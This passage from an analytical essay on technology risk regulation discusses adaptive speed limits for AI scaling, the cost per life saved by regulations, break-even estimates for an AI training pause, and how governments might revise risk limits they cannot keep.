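A regulator also knows less than the company it regulates, and both learn over time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who doesn't know how a company learns about its technology or exactly how much the company cares about harm to others. People can learn about the technology by scaling it up, which is risky if they can't undo it, or by waiting, which delays the benefits.

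Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a wide range of rules, including taxes, fixed caps and combinations of the two. They find that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result. Under this rule, the regulator sets the highest level the technology may reach at each date, revises later caps as evidence comes in, and charges nothing below the cap.

Suppose, for example, that another step in scaling brings society a gain of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 1 if it is dangerous. Society should want the step only if the chance that the technology is safe exceeds one half. The company counts only half the loss, so it wants the step whenever that chance exceeds one third.

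If the regulator puts the chance at 60 percent, it allows the step. A company that privately learns the chance is only 20 percent will stop on its own, which leaves society better off. A company that learns the chance is 40 percent will go ahead when society would rather it stopped, but a regulator without that information would have ordered the step anyway. On average, the regulator therefore does at least as well as if it had controlled the technology itself. If the regulator instead puts the chance at 40 percent, it forbids the step, even though a company with better information might know that the technology is safe. Society then loses some benefits, but the regulator cannot reliably tell this company from a reckless one.

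Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that provides this guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to replace. This matters because companies often press for exceptions once a rule is in place. Kelman's remedy for that pressure was to refuse to reopen the question. The adaptive limit does change, but only when the regulator learns something new about the technology.

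The result depends on several strong assumptions. The technology is either good or bad, and nobody can scale it back. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator can enforce the cap completely. The company may be much more willing to take risks than society, but it must lose something if the technology turns out to be bad. If a company would profit from a dangerous model, this last assumption fails, and its decision to go ahead could leave society worse off than the result guarantees. The analysis also includes only one company, so it leaves out the pressure to keep up with competitors. Koh and Sanguanmoo say the result still holds if waiting also gives researchers time to make a bad technology safe.

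The regulator sets the speed limit by a cost-benefit calculation, choosing the path with the highest expected payoff to society. This calculation requires a probability that the technology is bad and a value for the harm it would do. Someone who holds the limit-first view could still use an adaptive speed limit, but she would have to add her limit on risk to the calculation as a constraint. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't show that their guarantee would still hold with that constraint.

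## Testing a limit against its cost

Once a government has found the cheapest way to keep a limit, it knows roughly what the limit costs, and the people who have to pay may ask it to reconsider. Whether it should depends partly on how it chose the limit. British nuclear officials started from risks that workers and drivers already accepted, and the cost of safety had helped to shape those risks, so the officials have a reason to revisit the limit if that cost changes a lot. Someone who sets a limit because people have a right not to be endangered doesn't have that reason, but should still care if the same money could save more people elsewhere or if the limit itself puts people in danger.

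### The price a limit implies

In the three-measure example, the government must pay $20 million for each death that measure C prevents in order to meet a limit of 1 in 100,000. If the country has cheaper ways of saving lives that it isn't using, the government needs a reason to spend the money on C instead.

Real rules seem to differ much more than that. In 1986 John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, compared 44 US regulations. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling reports in *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* that his figures ran from $100,000 to $72 billion per life saved, and that a third of the rules cost more than $100 million per life. One of the cheapest entries in *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved* is a 1967 rule on steering columns, which saved 1,300 lives a year for about $100,000 each.

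*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues, collected estimates for 587 measures. The median medical measure cost $19,000 per year of life saved, the median injury-prevention measure $48,000, and the median control on toxic substances $2.8 million. Tengs and Graham then calculated from 185 measures that the United States could save 60,200 more lives a year by moving the same money to the most effective ones, and Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder".

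Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found a serious flaw in that calculation. Of the 90 environmental measures among the 185, 79 had never taken effect, mostly because EPA had rejected or never proposed them. Yet Tengs said she and Graham had treated only 20 of the 185 as wholly unused. For at least 59 measures, their calculation therefore seems to reallocate money that nobody was spending. Shifting money among EPA programs accounted for less than 2 percent of the lives they hoped to save.

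Discounting also affects the comparison. Morrall reduced the number of lives saved by 10 percent for each year before the deaths would have occurred. This cut his estimate for a workplace arsenic rule from 11.7 lives saved a year to about 0.35. Cancers often take decades to appear, so this method makes rules against carcinogens look very expensive. Heinzerling calculates that, with the agencies' own risk estimates and no discounting, all but two of the rules Morrall studied cost less than $5 million per life saved.

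Morrall (2003), in *Saving Lives*, replied that most of the specific criticisms rested on misrepresentations and mistakes. He extended his comparison to 76 rules issued between 1967 and 2001 and still found wide differences in the cost of saving a life. Rules against accidents and heart disease saved lives more cheaply than rules against cancer. Some of this variation is probably real, since costs differ widely between rules even in the agencies' figures. The figure of 60,200 lives is much more doubtful. Cost comparisons are most reliable when two measures prevent similar deaths at similar times and one budget could pay for either.

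People who reject aggregation can object that the comparison adds up deaths across people. Their objection is weaker here than when the benefits being added up are small conveniences, because the cheaper measure also saves lives. The government can still defend measure C if the remaining risk falls on a few neighbors, or if the company that creates the danger would pay. Otherwise the high price is a good reason to loosen the limit.

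### How much risk a pause must remove

Break-even analysis calculates how large a measure's benefit would have to be to justify its cost. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents it as a way to help officials when economists can't put a number on an important benefit.

Sunstein (2024) describes a US rule that requires better rear visibility in cars. The responsible department justified going ahead by pointing to benefits it couldn't quantify. Many of the victims are very young children, sometimes hit by their own parents, who then suffer lifelong anguish. The usual value of $9 million per life may leave out much of this harm. Suppose such a rule saves 15 lives a year and costs $150 million more than its measured benefits. It breaks even if the unmeasured benefits are worth $10 million per life saved. Officials still have to judge whether those benefits are worth at least that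 much.

We don't know how much risk a pause in AI training would remove. Jones uses a value of $10 million per life. At that value, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth $33 trillion to 330 million Americans.

The cost of a pause is also poorly known. In September 2026, Charlie_Guthmann asked in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* how much growth and welfare the world would lose, and noted that he hadn't seen great analysis of the question. One informal estimate from 2026 puts the AI revenue lost to a pause from 2028 to 2030 at about $112 trillion in present value. At that cost, a pause would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by 3.4 percentage points.

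That figure covers much more than the pause. It counts lost revenue up to 2040 and assumes that regulation after 2030 holds AI progress to half its unrestricted speed. Only about $1.8 trillion of the loss falls in 2028 and 2029. More than half of the undiscounted loss falls in 2039 and 2040, when AI companies are projected to earn up to $200 trillion a year without a pause, more than the world economy produces today.

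| Loss counted | Lives counted | Risk the pause must remove |
|---|---|---|
| $112 trillion in revenue up to 2040 | 330 million Americans at $10 million each | 3.4 points |
| The same | Americans, plus as many future people | 1.7 points |
| The same | 8 billion people at $2 million each | 0.7 points |
| $20 trillion, the immediate fall in US share prices in the same estimate | 330 million Americans at $10 million each | 0.6 points |
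| $1.8 trillion in revenue during 2028 and 2029 | 330 million Americans at $10 million each | 0.06 points |

Lost revenue can overstate the loss of welfare, because customers who don't buy AI services spend the money on something else, and the engineers, chips and electricity that would have produced the services can produce other things. It can also understate the loss, because customers often value a service at more than its price, and a pause would take that surplus away too. The fall in share prices is no better as a measure, because it counts only investors' losses. A limit on training would also leave existing models in use. As Charlie_Guthmann points out, companies could still adapt those models, improve the software around them and reorganize their work.

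The choice of whose lives to count matters as much as the cost. AI companies earn revenue worldwide, so it is inconsistent to weigh global losses against American lives alone. The table uses $2 million per life only to illustrate a lower average value, since most people in the world are poorer than Americans. If every life counts for $10 million, the break-even falls to 0.14 points. Counting future people lowers it further. In earlier work, Bostrom showed that even very long delays can be right in theory if they reduce existential risk and future generations count fully.

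Delayed medical progress raises the break-even. About 124 million people die every two years. If AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a two-year delay would result in about 12 million more deaths, as many as would be expected from a 0.15 percentage point increase in extinction risk. If AI would have prevented all of them, the delay would add about 1.5 points to the break-even. For a short pause, using the actual number of deaths is more realistic than using the death rate of 2.5 percent a year in Bostrom's models, which is more than three times the actual rate. He derives that rate from an average of 40 remaining years of life and applies it equally at every age.

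A pause can also have value without making AI any safer. If it only postpones a catastrophe by two years, everyone who would have died lives two years longer. At Jones's figure of $250,000 per year of life, and with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the delay is worth about $16 trillion to Americans.

Break-even analysis shows which risk estimates would change the decision, but not how much risk a pause would remove. Someone who puts the total risk at 1 percent can't justify a pause that has to remove 3.4 percentage points. Someone who accepts a survey median would need the pause to remove about two-thirds of the risk if the median is 5 percent, or one-third if it is 10 percent. If the break-even were 0.06 points, all of them could support the pause. People who hold the limit-first view don't have to accept the result, but they and the economists agree on what to do when the break-even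 is very low.

### Harm from the limit itself

A limit on risk can also cause deaths. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) gives the example of stricter airport security after the attacks of September 2001. It made flying less convenient, so some travelers drove instead, and more people died on the road.

They also argue that any expensive rule causes deaths by making people poorer. Suppose people spend a tenth of each extra dollar on their own health and safety, and every $10 million of that spending prevents one death. A rule that takes $100 million from them then causes about one death, so a rule that costs more than that per life saved would cause more deaths than it prevents. Broughel and Viscusi put this threshold at between $75 million and $123 million. Their update, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (2021), raises the range to between $83 million and $134 million.

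Measure C passes this test at $100 million per death, because spending $380 million on it would cause about four deaths and prevent 19. Studies that directly compare people's incomes and death rates give a much lower threshold of $8 million to $26 million. At $8 million, measure C would cause about 48 deaths, more than it would prevent. Broughel and Viscusi think these estimates are too low, because poor health also reduces people's incomes. The evidence that extra money lengthens lives is also mixed. One study of Swedish lottery players found that winning made them less likely to die, but a later one found no effect on adult mortality.

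White House budget officials used this argument in 1992, when they suspended their review of a proposed OSHA rule on air contaminants because the rule might raise mortality. Congress's audit office objected that nobody had shown that lower income causes the deaths, and that the argument was a cost-benefit test, which OSHA wasn't allowed to use. Broughel and Viscusi answer the second objection well. Their test compares only the deaths a rule prevents with the deaths it causes, so someone who refuses to put a price on life can't reject it on that ground. But it still adds up deaths across people, regardless of who created the danger.

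In climate policy, the most serious harm of this kind is energy poverty. If a carbon limit makes gas and electricity too expensive for poor families, some will cook over wood or dung and breathe the smoke. A government can often prevent this without loosening the limit, by exempting the poorest households or by making richer people cut their emissions more and pay for the difference. The harm counts against the limit only if no such arrangement is possible. If one is possible but the government refuses to make it, the government has to choose between two wrongs: loosening the limit or leaving poor families without affordable energy.

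Opponents of a pause argue that a government that forcibly stops companies from developing a treatment harms the patients who die waiting for it, much as someone who held back a surgeon would. A defender of the limit can reply that patients have no right to a cure that exposes everyone else to a risk of death. This reply works if the treatment depends on the dangerous training, but it doesn't justify blocking a treatment that existing models could produce.

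An AI limit can also help a rival take the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country whose rival is six months behind and doesn't slow down. At first the rival gets about 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader, so if the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to catch up. In the model, a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leading country's AI less likely to cause a catastrophe but makes a catastrophe somewhere in the world more likely, because the ceiling delays development mostly in the late stage and lets the rival catch up when models are most dangerous.

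This is a strong objection to a ceiling that one country adopts alone. Governments can respond by relaxing the ceiling or making an agreement. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up. After two years, it would need less than six months. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth keeping for both countries only until about month 19, so it would not hold for a two-year pause. If inspections cost half as much, it could last almost 32 months, and if they cost twice as much, it would fail from the start. These dates depend on what Gan assumes each country gains from cooperating and from winning, which nobody has measured.

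### When a limit can't be kept

A government may also find that it can't keep both a limit on risk and another promise. In Gan's model, a regulator that sets a ceiling on risk and a deadline for development can't keep to both if safety research is only half as productive as assumed. It would have to extend the permitted delay from 12 months to more than 16, or raise the ceiling on the monthly hazard from 0.049 to at least 0.082. Because Gan puts no price on risk, the calculation can't show whether a longer delay, with a greater chance that a rival takes the lead, is better than a higher ceiling.

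If the government has to exceed the limit, it can either relax the limit to a level it can achieve or keep the limit and record the breach. Governments now face this choice with the 1.5°C goal, which the world is about to exceed.

The case for changing the goal is that people need a rule they can follow. An engineer who builds a sea wall for 1.5°C because that is the official limit will build it too low. Officials who miss a target every year may stop taking it seriously and then neglect other targets they could still meet. It also seems unfair to blame a government for failing to do the impossible.

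Those who want to keep the goal can answer that engineers should use a forecast, which can openly differ from the goal. They can also compare the limit to a debt. A borrower who can't pay this year still owes the money, and the lender can demand an explanation, a plan and interest. If governments replaced 1.5°C with 1.8°C, the people of Tuvalu would lose their claim to compensation or to have the excess carbon removed, even though their islands would be in more danger. Governments would also learn that they can escape a limit by delaying until nobody can meet it.

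The argument from debt is stronger when the people who broke the limit also made it impossible to keep. Rich countries, for example, could have cut emissions sooner. A regulator that finds safety research less productive than anyone had reason to expect has done nothing wrong, so it has better grounds than those countries for changing a promise. It would still need to tell the public that the risk they face is now higher than it promised.

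Bankruptcy law also suggests how a limit might be revised fairly. It lets some borrowers escape what they owe, but a court decides, the borrower has to prove that she can't pay, and the lenders get a hearing. A government could treat a risk limit the same way, with an independent body making the decision and the people who would bear the extra risk having a chance to object. The company or country asking for relief would have to present facts that weren't known when the limit was set, since any cost that everyone expected could have been considered then. In February 2026, Anthropic released itself from its pledge to pause without meeting any of these conditions.
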